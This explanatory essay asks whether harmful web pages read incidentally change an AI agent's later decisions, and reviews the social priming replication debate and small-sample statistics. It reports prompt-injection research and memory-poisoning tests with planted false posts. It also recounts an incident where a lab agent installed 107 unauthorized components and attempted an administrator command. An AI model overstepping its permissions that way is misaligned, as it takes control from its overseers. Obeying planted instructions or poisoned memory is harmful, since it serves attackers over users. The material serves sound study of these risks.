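# Incidental exposure to harmful material and the later behavior of AI agents

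## What counts as incidental exposure and as a change in later behavior

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It takes in web pages, files and messages that nobody has checked beforehand, and some of them contain harmful material such as fraud tips, threats, gore or abuse. Exposure is incidental when the agent encounters such material during a task, nobody requested it for its harmful content, and there is no instruction to act on it. Whether this exposure changes what the agent does afterwards is an empirical question.

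Suppose a user asks an agent to compile a report on complaints about a payment company. While searching, the agent opens several pages, including a forum thread of tips for tricking elderly customers out of their savings. The thread is almost useless for the report, so the agent moves on. Three steps later, it must decide whether to email the draft to an outside address that the user mentioned but never approved, and whether to delete a folder of old files that may be backups. Exposure would have an effect if the agent made either decision differently because the thread was harmful.

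A tool output is the text that a tool call returns. Retrieval means fetching outside text by search or lookup and giving it to the model. The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output: the user's request, the developer's instructions, the agent's earlier messages and the tool outputs, including the forum thread. The trajectory is the full record of the run, in order. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also calls this record a "transcript" or "trace", and OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a trace as the log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps.

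Anthropic distinguishes the record of a run, or trajectory, from the outcome, meaning the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database. Exposure can also change the trajectory without changing the outcome. An agent might remark on how vile the forum thread is, or write in a sourer tone for a while, and still send the right email to the right person.

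### How a page can matter three steps later

Reading a page does not change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. At every step, the software around the model assembles a context, and the probabilities of the next output depend on the weights, that context and the sampling settings. So the forum thread can affect the email only if something derived from it is in the context when the agent decides. If two runs have identical contexts at that moment, the agent is equally likely to send the email in both, whatever it read earlier.

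When a page affects an agent's later behavior, it is usually because the page is still in the context. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) ran a research agent that read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the agent wrote its final answer, the context held 335,279 tokens, 96.3% of them from file contents, and still included the first document. Models recall details less accurately as the context fills up, so a page can remain there without having much effect on what the agent does.

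When a long run outgrows the context window, developers compress the context. In a second run of the same agent, the software replaced the whole conversation with a summary of about 2,800 tokens once the context passed 180,000 tokens. In He's test, the summary contained all three facts central to the task but none of three obscure figures from the appendices. A harmful passage with no bearing on the task might be dropped like the appendix figures, or it might be kept because it was so odd. The test did not include such a passage.

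The material a summary does include can change how the agent behaves. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) describes a test that replaced a summary's contents with made-up, irrelevant material but kept its format, position and length budget fixed. The agent then made between 3 and 23 more retrieval calls in each of the 20 repetitions. It may have been checking entries that did not fit together, but the paper leaves this open.

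Replacing old tool outputs with a short placeholder also saves room in the context window, and it takes less compute. This removes the forum thread but leaves the agent's own notes about it. An experimenter who deletes the thread before the test but keeps those notes has therefore not removed the exposure.

Memory files and other saved files outlast the session. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested this route with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that wake at intervals to check mail and feeds. They planted posts with false advice, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security hole, on a private copy of a social network for agents. The agents read the posts in the background, did unrelated work, and received either one of several requests to save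 their notes or no request. The researchers then reset the session and asked a question to which the false advice was relevant.

When agents were not asked to save anything, nothing from the posts reached their memory files and 0% of their later answers were misled. This is expected, since nothing from the posts survived the reset. After a casual hint to jot down anything interesting, the agents saved the false content 26.7% of the time and 17.8% of later answers were misled. An explicit request to review the day and save useful findings raised those figures to 91.1% and 75.6%. These results show that false content can affect later answers through saved memory, but the agents had stored a wrong fact about the same thing they were later asked. This is quite different from an agent becoming careless with someone's files after reading a thread about fraud.

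### Prompt injection, harmful requests and training

Prompt injection is text planted in a page or file that instructs the agent to do something its user did not ask for. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that it works because trusted instructions and outside data reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, with no hard boundary between them. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Nearly all of them tried to override the agent's task directly. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%.

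If an agent obeys a command in a text it reads, the command explains its behavior, and the text need not be harmful in any other way. An exposure study therefore has to use pages that contain no commands to the agent. Such pages can be hard to identify because fraud advice tends to be written in the imperative ("tell her the account is frozen"). Those imperatives address a human reader who has a victim in mind, though, and a model that took them as orders would be making the mistake that prompt injection exploits. A careful study would rewrite them as description, or at least check whether the agent's later actions match them.

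Exposure is not incidental when an agent retrieves harmful material to answer a harmful request. If a user asks how to defraud pensioners and the agent fetches a forum thread to answer, a harmful reply may show only that the agent found what it was looking for.

Training on harmful text changes the weights, so it affects every later run, including those whose context contains nothing harmful. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Incidental exposure, by contrast, lasts only as long as whatever carries the material, such as the agent's context.

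### Harmful text inside the task itself

The effect of incidental exposure on later behavior is most easily confused with how a model handles harmful text that is part of its current task. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied such handling in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They had an uncensored model answer harmful questions in ten categories, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence, and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. They paired each answer with nine tasks that are harmless in themselves and gave every pair to nine models, for 12,213 replies per model. The same classifier judged the replies, and it agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time on a sample of 600.

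Their main measure is the share of entries that led to a harmful reply. Averaged over the nine tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest share (0.448) and Llama 3 the lowest (0.043). GPT-5.2 (0.355) did worse than the much older GPT-4 Turbo (0.217). Scores varied just as widely between tasks. The last column below is a groundedness score, where 5 means that a harmful reply drew fully on the supplied text.

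| Task | Harmful reply rate, average of nine models | Groundedness of harmful replies (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.512 | 4.94 |
| Summarization | 0.400 | 4.96 |
| Explanation | 0.352 | 4.94 |
| Story writing | 0.325 | 4.75 |
| Polishing | 0.319 | 4.94 |
| Extension | 0.268 | 4.84 |
| Dissemination | 0.145 | 4.65 |
| Style writing | 0.095 | 3.02 |
| Topic writing | 0.071 | 3.19 |

Chu and colleagues hold that a conscientious human translator would refuse such material, and that a model should too. This is disputable, since courts and content moderators need translations of threats, but either way the study doesn't measure later behavior. It scores the reply that works on the harmful text and sets no further task. A faithful translation of a violent passage is also violent, so the classifier flags it. The groundedness scores near 5 are consistent with most of the harm in the output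 coming from the input. The study also has no harmless counterpart to each entry, which it would need to measure how the harmful content affected the model.

Topic writing comes closest to a carry-over. The model takes a topic from the supplied text and writes new posts about a fictitious ethnic group, mostly from its own knowledge. This task has the lowest rate in the table, and the model is still instructed to follow the harmful text's topic. To measure later behavior with these materials, a researcher would have to let the model finish the translation, give it an unrelated decision such as the email, and compare the result with runs in which the model first translated harmless text.

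Two of the side experiments bear on incidental exposure. Both used a translation task with 94 entries from the hate category, and human annotators judged the results. When the prompt asked for a safety check first, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful reply rate fell from 1.000 to 0.277, and the rates of five other models ended up below 0.05. So the models could often recognize the material but did not act on that ability by default. In the other experiment, the researchers mixed in harmless text, and cutting the harmful share from 100% to 10% raised the harmful reply rate by between 0.29 and 0.49 in four of six models. On the open web, a harmful passage will often sit inside a longer, mostly harmless page, the condition in which these models were least likely to refuse.

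### The exposure effect as a difference between two versions of a run

Bad behavior after an agent reads a harmful page does not by itself show that the page caused it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports a real incident that illustrates how hard the cause is to establish, although the content involved was ordinary. The head of a university lab forwarded a thread about a software tool to the lab's agent for discussion. Within twelve minutes, the agent had installed 107 unauthorized components and attempted a command with administrator rights. The logs from about two weeks of earlier operation with the same access contain nothing comparable.

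Cuadros and Maiga say the case does not isolate the thread's content as a cause. The agent had recommended installing the same tool six hours earlier, before an instruction to stand down. Its guidelines included both asking first and being resourceful before asking, and just before the installation the lab head had written "continué", which the agent took as approval. Isolating the content's effect would require repeating the same afternoon without the thread.

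With software one can come close to having it. A researcher can copy a trajectory up to the moment before the page opens and continue it in two versions, one with the harmful page and one with a matched control: harmless text of the same length, form and topic, in the same place. The exposure effect is the difference in later behavior between the two. Let Y be the behavior of interest, say 1 if the agent sends the unapproved email and 0 if it does not. Outputs vary from run to run even when nothing else does, so one pair of runs settles little, and the definition uses the average over many, written E:

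exposure effect = E[Y(harmful)] − E[Y(matched harmless)]

With a yes-or-no behavior, each average is simply the probability that the agent does it.

Every part of the match between the harmful page and its control matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates why form does: identical harmful answers can lead to reckless advice when they appear as examples to continue, but not when they appear as quoted excerpts. Topic is the hardest part to match. A page on how to spot fraud shares most of its vocabulary with the forum thread, but it might make an agent more careful than usual, which would widen the difference even if the harmful page had no effect. Using several different controls gives some protection against this.

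Many studies use a no-text baseline instead, the same task with nothing added to the context. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, define their effects this way for what they call passive exposure, extra content that comes without an instruction to endorse it. The two comparisons are related by simple algebra:

E[Y(harmful)] − E[Y(no text)] = exposure effect + (E[Y(matched harmless)] − E[Y(no text)])

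The term in parentheses is the effect of reading any such text at all, and it can be large. In one of their experiments, neutral passages raised models' preference for remote work by 7.87 percentage points compared with no text. If an opinion in favor of remote work had raised the preference by 10 points from the same baseline, nearly 8 of those points would have come from reading about the subject and about 2 from the opinion. An opinion against remote work that lowered the preference by 8 points relative to the neutral passages would have appeared to have almost no effect when compared with no text.

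The no-text baseline is the right one for a developer deciding whether an agent should open outside pages at all, but comparing against it does not show whether the harmfulness of a page caused the change in the agent's behavior.

Studies in this literature often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If agents delete 5 files on average after seeing the harmful page and 4 after the control, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, d is 0.5. When a model's runs barely vary, the standard deviation is small, so even a trivial difference can produce a large d.

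A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the agent sends the unapproved email in 12 of 100 runs after the forum thread and in 8 of 100 after the control, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points and the interval is about −4 to +12. The data are therefore consistent with a sizable harm, no effect or a small benefit.

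Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 100 runs of each version, a true rise from 8% to 12% would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only about one time in six. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 900 runs of each, so a null result from the smaller study is weak evidence that the page had no effect.

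## Social priming in people: the findings and their replications

Social priming is the claim that brief exposure to a word, image or idea changes people's later social behavior without their noticing. After 1996 it became one of the most celebrated ideas in social psychology, but it lost that standing when other laboratories repeated the experiments and mostly could not reproduce the results.

The idea of social priming grew out of semantic priming, a simpler effect in which a person who has just seen the word "nurse" recognizes the word "doctor" faster than a person who has just seen "cat". The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so activating one makes the others easier to retrieve. Nobody in the dispute doubts this. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) explains that social priming adds a further step,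 in which the activated concept also influences what the person does. Someone who reads words about old age should then walk more slowly, as well as recognize "wrinkle" faster. The failed replications concern this effect on behavior.

### Old age and walking speed

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, gave students at New York University what looked like a language test. Each of its 30 items had five jumbled words, and the student had to make a sentence from four of them. One version included words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "forgetful", while the other used neutral words such as "thirsty" and "private". The researchers left out any word related to slowness, so a slower walk could come only from the wider stereotype of old people. As each student left, a confederate pretending to wait for a professor used a hidden stopwatch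 to time the student's walk down 9.75 meters of corridor.

Students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. A second run of the same experiment gave 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. Each run had 30 students, about 15 per version, and the effect sizes (Cohen's d) were about 1.04 and 0.79. A d of 1 would be 15 points on an IQ test. The researchers checked two other explanations with separate groups of students. Only one of 19 students noticed that the words related to old age, and the words did not make students sadder.

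Another experiment in the same paper is closer to harmful reading. Thirty-four students unscrambled sentences with rude words ("bother", "intrude"), polite words or neutral ones, then went to find the experimenter, who was talking to someone else. Those who had read the rude words waited 326 seconds on average before interrupting, compared with 519 for the neutral words and 558 for the polite ones. But 21 of the 34 never interrupted in the ten minutes allowed, so these averages depend heavily on the 13 who did.

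The first sign of trouble came within two years, but few people recognized it. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack describes it in *Elderly Priming*, an essay published on Replication Index in August 2026. In two studies by Dijksterhuis and colleagues (1998), people who had read words about old age walked only slightly more slowly than a neutral group. The effects were 0.25 and 0.29 standard deviations, and neither was statistically significant. Other participants read the same kind of words and then judged one particular old person, Princess Juliana, the Dutch Queen Mother. They walked faster than both other groups, and this reversal became the headline result. Dijksterhuis and colleagues noted that the slowing was weak and suggested that a judgment task between the words and the walk had removed most of it.

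That may be right, but an effect that shrinks by three quarters after a short unrelated task would matter little outside the laboratory, where people nearly always do something else between reading and acting.

By 2012, eight articles had reported 15 tests of elderly priming, and several of these tests found the effect only under a special condition, such as in people who scored high on self-consciousness. A pooled estimate on Replication Index, corrected for the tendency of journals to publish successes, puts the effect at d = 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If 0.42 were the true value, a study of 30 people would reach significance about one time in five, and two such studies would both do so about 4% of the time.

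### Did the experimenters' expectations slow people down?

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking study in Brussels with 120 students, using two hidden infrared sensors 9.75 meters apart instead of a stopwatch. The test forms came in sealed envelopes, so the experimenters did not know who had which version, and none of them knew the original study. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, a trivial difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Given the spread of the times, a full extra second of the kind reported in 1996 is well outside the plausible range, but a smaller effect remains possible. A study with 60 people per group would miss a true d of 0.42 more than a third of the time.

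Their other experiment tested whether the experimenters' own beliefs could produce the slowdown. Doyen and colleagues recruited ten experimenters and, in an hour's briefing, told five that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly and the other five that the words would make people walk faster. To strengthen the belief, they made each experimenter's first participant a confederate who acted as predicted. Each experimenter then tested five real participants, 50 in all, and this time could see who had received the old-age words.

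The researchers also told the experimenters that the infrared sensors were unreliable and asked them to time each walk with a stopwatch. This gave two timings of each walk, one from the sensors and one from an experimenter who had expectations about the result.

| What the experimenter expected of the old-age words | Timing method | Old-age words (seconds) | Neutral words (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
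| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 | 6.01 |

When experimenters expected participants to slow down, the infrared sensors showed that they did, by 0.43 seconds. When experimenters expected the opposite, the stopwatch showed a speed-up of 0.63 seconds that the sensors did not detect, so it came from how the experimenters used the stopwatch. The experimenters' expectations affected walking time more than the words participants had read. On the infrared sensors, people tested by experimenters who expected faster walking took about 0.7 seconds less than the rest, whichever words they had read.

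Doyen and colleagues conclude that the effect needs both the priming words and a suitable expectation, because primed participants walked no faster than the others when faster walking was expected. I would put less weight on this conclusion than on the failed replication, because the study had only about a dozen people in each group.

The design also lacks a condition in which experimenters wrongly believed that a participant had read the old-age words, so the slowdown could have come entirely from how experimenters treated the participants who had read them.

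The experiment also does not prove that expectations produced the 1996 result. Bargh and colleagues reported that the experimenter who handed out the test had packed the forms in advance and picked them at random, although Doyen and colleagues wrote that the paper reported no precautions for him. But he came back into the room when the student had finished, and Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the sheets revealed the condition. He could have learned the condition that way, but nobody can now establish whether he did.

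Bargh replied in a 2012 blog post that an old-age word in all 30 items might have alerted the students, that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness, and that the instructions had drawn attention to walking. Replication Index points out that the Brussels paper contains no such instruction, and that the Brussels team had surveyed 80 people to find words that French speakers connect with old age. A member of the team later told a journalist that they had run a further replication to meet Bargh's objections and again had not found the effect. Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming prominently in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged the leading researchers to settle the matter with rigorous replications of their own. They never ran the joint study, which with 400 participants would have had a 98% chance of detecting a d of 0.40.

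### Hostile sentences and the judgment of a stranger

Hostility priming is the nearest human parallel to an agent that reads threats or abuse. Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer introduced it in 1979, and Bargh and colleagues based their own sentence test on it. Participants saw sets of four words and underlined three that made a sentence. Some sets allowed only violent sentences, such as "hand break his nose", which could make "break his hand" or "break his nose". For some participants 80% of the sentences described hostile acts, and for others 20% did.

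A different researcher, supposedly running an unrelated study, then gave the participants a story about a man named Donald, whose behavior could seem hostile or merely firm. For example, he insists that a waitress replace all the silverware because it is dirty. Participants rated Donald from 0 to 10 on several traits, and his hostility score combined six of them, including "hostile", "unfriendly" and "kind" (reverse-scored). They also rated single acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house.

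In the most relevant conditions, people who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile than the others did, a very large difference on an 11-point scale. The study had only 96 participants across 24 combinations of conditions, four in each. Wyer has since said that the published statistics may contain an error. A similar study that he and Srull published in 1980 had standard deviations about six times as large. In 2004, DeCoster and Claypool pooled studies of priming and judgments of other people and found a more modest effect, with a d of 0.35 (interval 0.30 to 0.41).

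McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017) then organized a much larger test, reported in *Registered Replication Report*. Twenty-six laboratories followed a single protocol, which Wyer had vetted. They preregistered it, publicly fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before they saw any data. The main analysis covered 5,610 participants from the 22 laboratories that had at least 100 people in each condition.

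People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated the man in the story 0.08 points more hostile, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.16. This difference is statistically significant but practically negligible. It is a d of about 0.06, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.12, far below the 0.35 of the earlier literature. To detect an effect this small 80% of the time, a study would need 4,362 people in each condition. For the single acts, the difference was also 0.08 points, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

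The replication differed from the original in several ways. The original sentences had been lost, so McCarthy and colleagues wrote and pretested new ones. They also renamed Donald "Ronald" because of the 2016 election. More seriously, participants worked through a long booklet of tasks in large groups, which Wyer had warned beforehand might matter. McCarthy and colleagues reply that Srull and Wyer also used a long packet of tasks in 1980 and still found the effect. The results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance, which makes it hard to attribute the overall result to a bad translation or a careless site.

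*A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) directly addressed the objections. Its 29 laboratories tested people at computers, and the control group unscrambled no hostile sentences. With the earlier materials, 2,123 people showed an effect of d = 0.09 (interval −0.04 to 0.22). Each laboratory also wrote its own sentences and story, trying them out on local participants first. With these materials, 2,579 people showed an effect of d = 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15). Neither result is significant, and both intervals lie below 0.35.

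The two projects rule out an effect as large as the published literature had suggested for this method, but they tested a narrow case. Unscrambling "break his nose" is very different from reading a vivid account of an assault, and the studies measured participants' opinions of a fictional man, not how they treated anyone. People might still react to longer or more disturbing material.

### Seventy close replications

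Mac Giolla and colleagues looked beyond walking speed and hostility, searching for every close replication of a social priming finding, meaning a study that tried to follow the original's materials and procedure as exactly as possible. They found 70 replications of 49 findings, with 30,372 participants compared with 3,087 in the original studies. The effect was smaller than in the original in 94% of the replications, and the average effect size (d) was 0.14, down from 0.72 in the originals. Only 12 of the 70 replications (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction.

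All 12 came from teams that included an author of the original study. Such teams ran 18 replications, with an average d of 0.40. Independent teams ran the other 52 and had no successes, and their average d was 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03. (The count of zero sits oddly with the hostility project's 0.08 points, which just reached significance. Counting that as a success would spoil the round number without making the effect any bigger.)

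The two sets of replications differ in more than who ran them, so the original authors' 12 successes in 18 attempts can't establish whether they bent their results or had a skill that others lack. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, so 11 of the 12 successes had no preregistration. The successful studies were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants against 132 for the rest. Independent teams tested only 35 of the 49 findings, and only the original authors retested the other 14. Authors can also choose which of their own replications to publish. Bargh's second walking study appeared in the same paper as the first, and there is no way to know whether it would have been published if it had failed.

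Still, the split counts against the claim that the effects are general. More than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, which makes a shared lack of skill implausible. Some defenders argue that priming depends on subtle conditions that outsiders fail to recreate. If so, one would expect some outsiders to recreate them by chance and get different results from the rest, but the independent results varied no more than sampling error alone would predict. A better test would be for original authors and skeptics to run the same preregistered protocol side by side.

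### The defense and its critics

Defenders of priming answer that replicators have picked a handful of famous, fragile studies and that the literature as a whole supports the effect. In *On priming action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) summarize their meta-analysis, which pooled 352 effects from 133 studies. In these studies, people saw words connected with an action or goal and then did a task. The average effect size (d) was 0.35, and it fell only to 0.31 after a correction that estimates how many unfavorable results are missing and fills them in. Effects were stronger when the goal mattered to the participants, as theories of motivation predict.

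Weingarten and colleagues also examined the distribution of the significant p-values, known as the p-curve. Real effects produce many very small p-values and few just under the 0.05 threshold. The studies showed some of this pattern, and the team concluded that selective reporting could not explain all the evidence. But the curve was flatter than expected even for studies with only a 33% chance of detecting their effects. When the chance of detection is that low, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

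Dolores Albarracín, who co-authored that meta-analysis, and her colleague Wenhao Dai object that replicators often fail to check whether old materials still bring the intended concept to mind (Albarracin and Dai, 2021, *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*). In a replication of Albarracín's own work on words about action and inaction, the team's check failed to show that the materials did this. The objection is fair for that study, because a prime has to activate a concept before anyone can test the effects of activating it. It has less force against the cases above. McCarthy and colleagues pretested their sentences for hostility, and the Brussels students who had read the old-age words picked out a picture of an old person more often than chance when asked what the words were about.

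Albarracín and Dai also stress that the meaning of a prime depends on its context. Players in a cooperation game became less cooperative after seeing the words "nice act" and more cooperative after seeing "act nice", apparently because "nice act" suggested that they had already been nice enough. If so, reading about a kind of behavior could make people either more or less likely to engage in it. That is plausible, but it makes it more important to state the expected direction in advance, because otherwise almost any result can count as a success.

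Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, distinguish between two designs for priming experiments. In the first, every participant sees many primes of each kind, and researchers measure the response to each one. In the weapons identification task, for example, a face appears just before an object that the participant must quickly classify as a gun or a tool. Each person serves as their own comparison, so differences between people add little noise. Sherman and Rivers hold that effects of this type are robust, and that researchers have replicated some of them very widely. The walking and hostility studies used the second design, which gives each person one version and compares groups. Sherman and Rivers say that nobody knows how many effects of this type are real, because the replicated studies are not a representative sample.

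Another defense, from Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023) in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, is that participants in the replications may have been bored. They reviewed 36 multi-laboratory replication projects, on priming and other topics, and counted four successes. Many projects had discarded 20 to 40% of their data, often because people failed attention checks, and in quite a few the manipulation had not worked. They argue that a researcher testing a new theory has a strong incentive to keep participants engaged, while one contributing a small share of a large project mainly wants to finish. They admit that they cannot prove this, and that more than a dozen such projects had tested priming "with essentially zero success". Disengagement could explain part of the first hostility result, which came from crowded lecture halls, but it is a weaker explanation for the later one,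 which came from laboratories.

The largest defense of social priming is a 2023 meta-analysis by Dai, Albarracín and colleagues, which covers 862 effects from 351 studies, with an average d of 0.37. They conclude that priming is real and robust. Schimmack disputes that conclusion in *Priming*, published on Replication Index in August 2026. One correction for publication bias lowers the average to 0.29, and the few preregistered studies average about 0.02. He argues that a meta-analysis has the same faults as the studies in it, and that an average over hundreds of different procedures does not identify any one procedure that works reliably.

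The preregistered figure is less decisive than it looks because, as Dai and colleagues also point out, only three of the 224 reports in the analysis mentioned preregistration. But the independent replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected are far more numerous and give almost exactly the same figure. The obvious reply would be a walking or hostility procedure that independent researchers can run and get the effect, but defenders have not yet produced one.

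Schimmack accepts that cues people notice can influence what they do, and mainly disputes influence that people are unaware of. About 84% of the effects in the 2023 analysis came from visible primes. The dispute over awareness has no bearing on whether an exposure effect exists in an AI agent.

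## Why small studies overstate effects, and how far that lesson applies to language models

The average effect in social priming fell from a d of 0.72 in the original studies to 0.14 in close replications. Part of that fall is a statistical effect that would have occurred even if every original researcher had been careful and honest, as long as journals preferred significant results.

### What 15 people per group can detect

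An experiment the size of the walking studies has two groups of 15 people. The usual test divides the difference between the group means by its standard error, the amount such a difference typically varies by chance. In units of Cohen's d, the standard error is about √(2/n), where n is the number of people per group, so here it is about √(2/15), or 0.365. With 30 people in total, the difference must be at least 2.05 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, so the smallest significant d is 2.05 × 0.365 = 0.75. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* calls this the critical effect size and recommends that researchers check whether an effect that large is plausible.

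Now suppose the true d is 0.2. An estimate reaches 0.75 only if it lands at least one and a half standard errors above the truth, which happens about 7% of the time. In a little under 1% of studies, the estimate is significant but has the wrong sign. Power is therefore about 8%, and every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 3.7 times the true effect.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. Its formula gives a ratio of about 4.6 for this study, and about 9% of the significant results have the wrong sign. The table extends the calculation to larger groups. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) works through the case of 33 people. *How a power analysis implicitly reveals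 the smallest effect size* (Lakens, 2017) gives the critical value for 86.

| People per group | Smallest significant d | Power if the true d is 0.2 | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 8% | 4.6 |
| 33 | 0.49 | 13% | 3.1 |
| 86 | 0.30 | 26% | 2.0 |
| 394 | 0.14 | 80% | 1.1 |

A small sample does not bias an estimate by itself. If 100 laboratories ran the 15-person version and published everything, their results would vary widely, but the average would be close to 0.2. The bias comes from publishing only significant results in the expected direction. About seven of the 100 laboratories would get such a result, with an average d of about 0.93, and readers who saw only those seven would see a large effect that seven laboratories seemed to have confirmed independently.

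Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017) tested whether the studies cited in the priming chapter of Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had been selected for significance. They took 31 studies from the 12 articles the chapter cites and estimated each study's power from its own result. The median was 57%, so roughly 18 of the 31 should have been significant, but all 31 were. Either some failures stayed unpublished or researchers adjusted their analyses until they got significant results. The true power was probably even lower, because the estimates come from results already selected for significance. Kahneman missed this problem even though he and Amos Tversky had warned against overconfidence in small samples in 1971.

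"Small" here means small relative to the effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, a significant difference (p = 0.015). But known influences on the sex ratio of births mostly shift it by a point or less, and a difference below 6.5 points would not have been significant in this survey. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant estimate would be about 25 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

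### Flexible analysis

The calculation so far assumes that researchers run one test and report it. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated what happens when researchers have some choice. They generated random data with no effect in it, so a single test would be significant 5% of the time. Measuring two related outcomes and reporting whichever was significant, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten people per group when the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%, choosing whether to adjust for gender raised it to 11.7%, and running three conditions with the option to drop one raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four had a 60.7% chance of finding a significant result.

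Simmons and colleagues also used the kinds of flexibility they had simulated to produce an impossible result with real people. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcomes, conditions or participants to reach statistical significance. They had thought this was a minor offense until simulations showed how much damage it did.

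*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) points out that a researcher may run only one test and still have a false-positive rate well above 5%, if different data would have led to a different test. For example, it can be sensible either to exclude three odd participants or to keep them. If the researcher decides after seeing the data, the p-value is misleading, because its calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. This fault is hard for researchers to see in their own work, because those who know they ran only one analysis conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the criticism doesn't apply to them.

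### New moderators after a failure

A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. Priming researchers have proposed many, such as self-consciousness, a judgment task between the priming words and the measured walk, and what Belgians associate with old age. Any of them could be real, but moderators are easy to think of once a result is known.

Gelman and Loken imagine a study in which Democrats and Republicans take a mathematics test framed around either health care or the military, to test the theory that the framing matters. A researcher who found the effect only in men could say that men are more ideological, and one who found it only in women could say that women are more sensitive to context. The theory would also fit a significant difference between men and women with no significant effect in either group. Dozens of statistical patterns are compatible with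 this one theory. A researcher who checks ten independent yes-or-no moderators has a 40% chance of finding at least one that looks significant when none of them matters.

Small studies are especially bad at testing moderators. If a moderator eliminates an effect completely, detecting that requires running two versions of the experiment and comparing their effects, which takes four times as many people in total as detecting the original effect. For an original effect of d = 0.2, 80% power requires over 3,000 people. A subgroup of 15 provides almost no evidence for a moderator.

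A moderator proposed after a failed replication is still useful as a prediction. Researchers can rerun the experiment with and without the moderator, and the effect should appear in only one version. If the proposer responds to a failed prediction by switching to another moderator, no result could count against the theory.

### What each remedy fixes

Preregistration deals with flexible analysis, including the choice of outcome, exclusions and sample size. Researchers can still report moderators they found after the fact, but as ideas for the next study rather than as predictions. Preregistration doesn't increase statistical power, so a preregistered study with 15 people per group still can't reliably detect a d of 0.2. If journals don't publish its null result, the published record is as distorted as before.

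Larger samples let smaller effects reach significance, so significant results exaggerate less. But larger samples barely reduce the false positives that flexible analysis produces. A researcher who reports the better of two outcomes has a false-positive rate of nearly 10% whether each group has 20 people or 2,000, though with 2,000 the false effect will be tiny.

Multi-laboratory replication can do more than either alone, mainly because it usually includes both. It also tests moderators that vary between sites, such as culture or the experimenter's skill, as the first hostility project did. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) note that journals have accepted several such projects before anyone collected data, which removes the publication filter. Using many laboratories cannot fix a poor shared protocol, because they will all get the same uninformative result.

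### Where language models differ from people

Psychologists could reasonably argue about whether words about old age affect walking speed at all, but the equivalent question for a language model is nearly settled in advance. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that models of the usual design turn different prompts into different internal states, except at weight settings that have zero probability of occurring. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of this result to the probabilities the model gives its possible next words. The proofs treat weights as exact real numbers, while computers round them, but in practice adding a page to the context still nearly always changes the probabilities a little.

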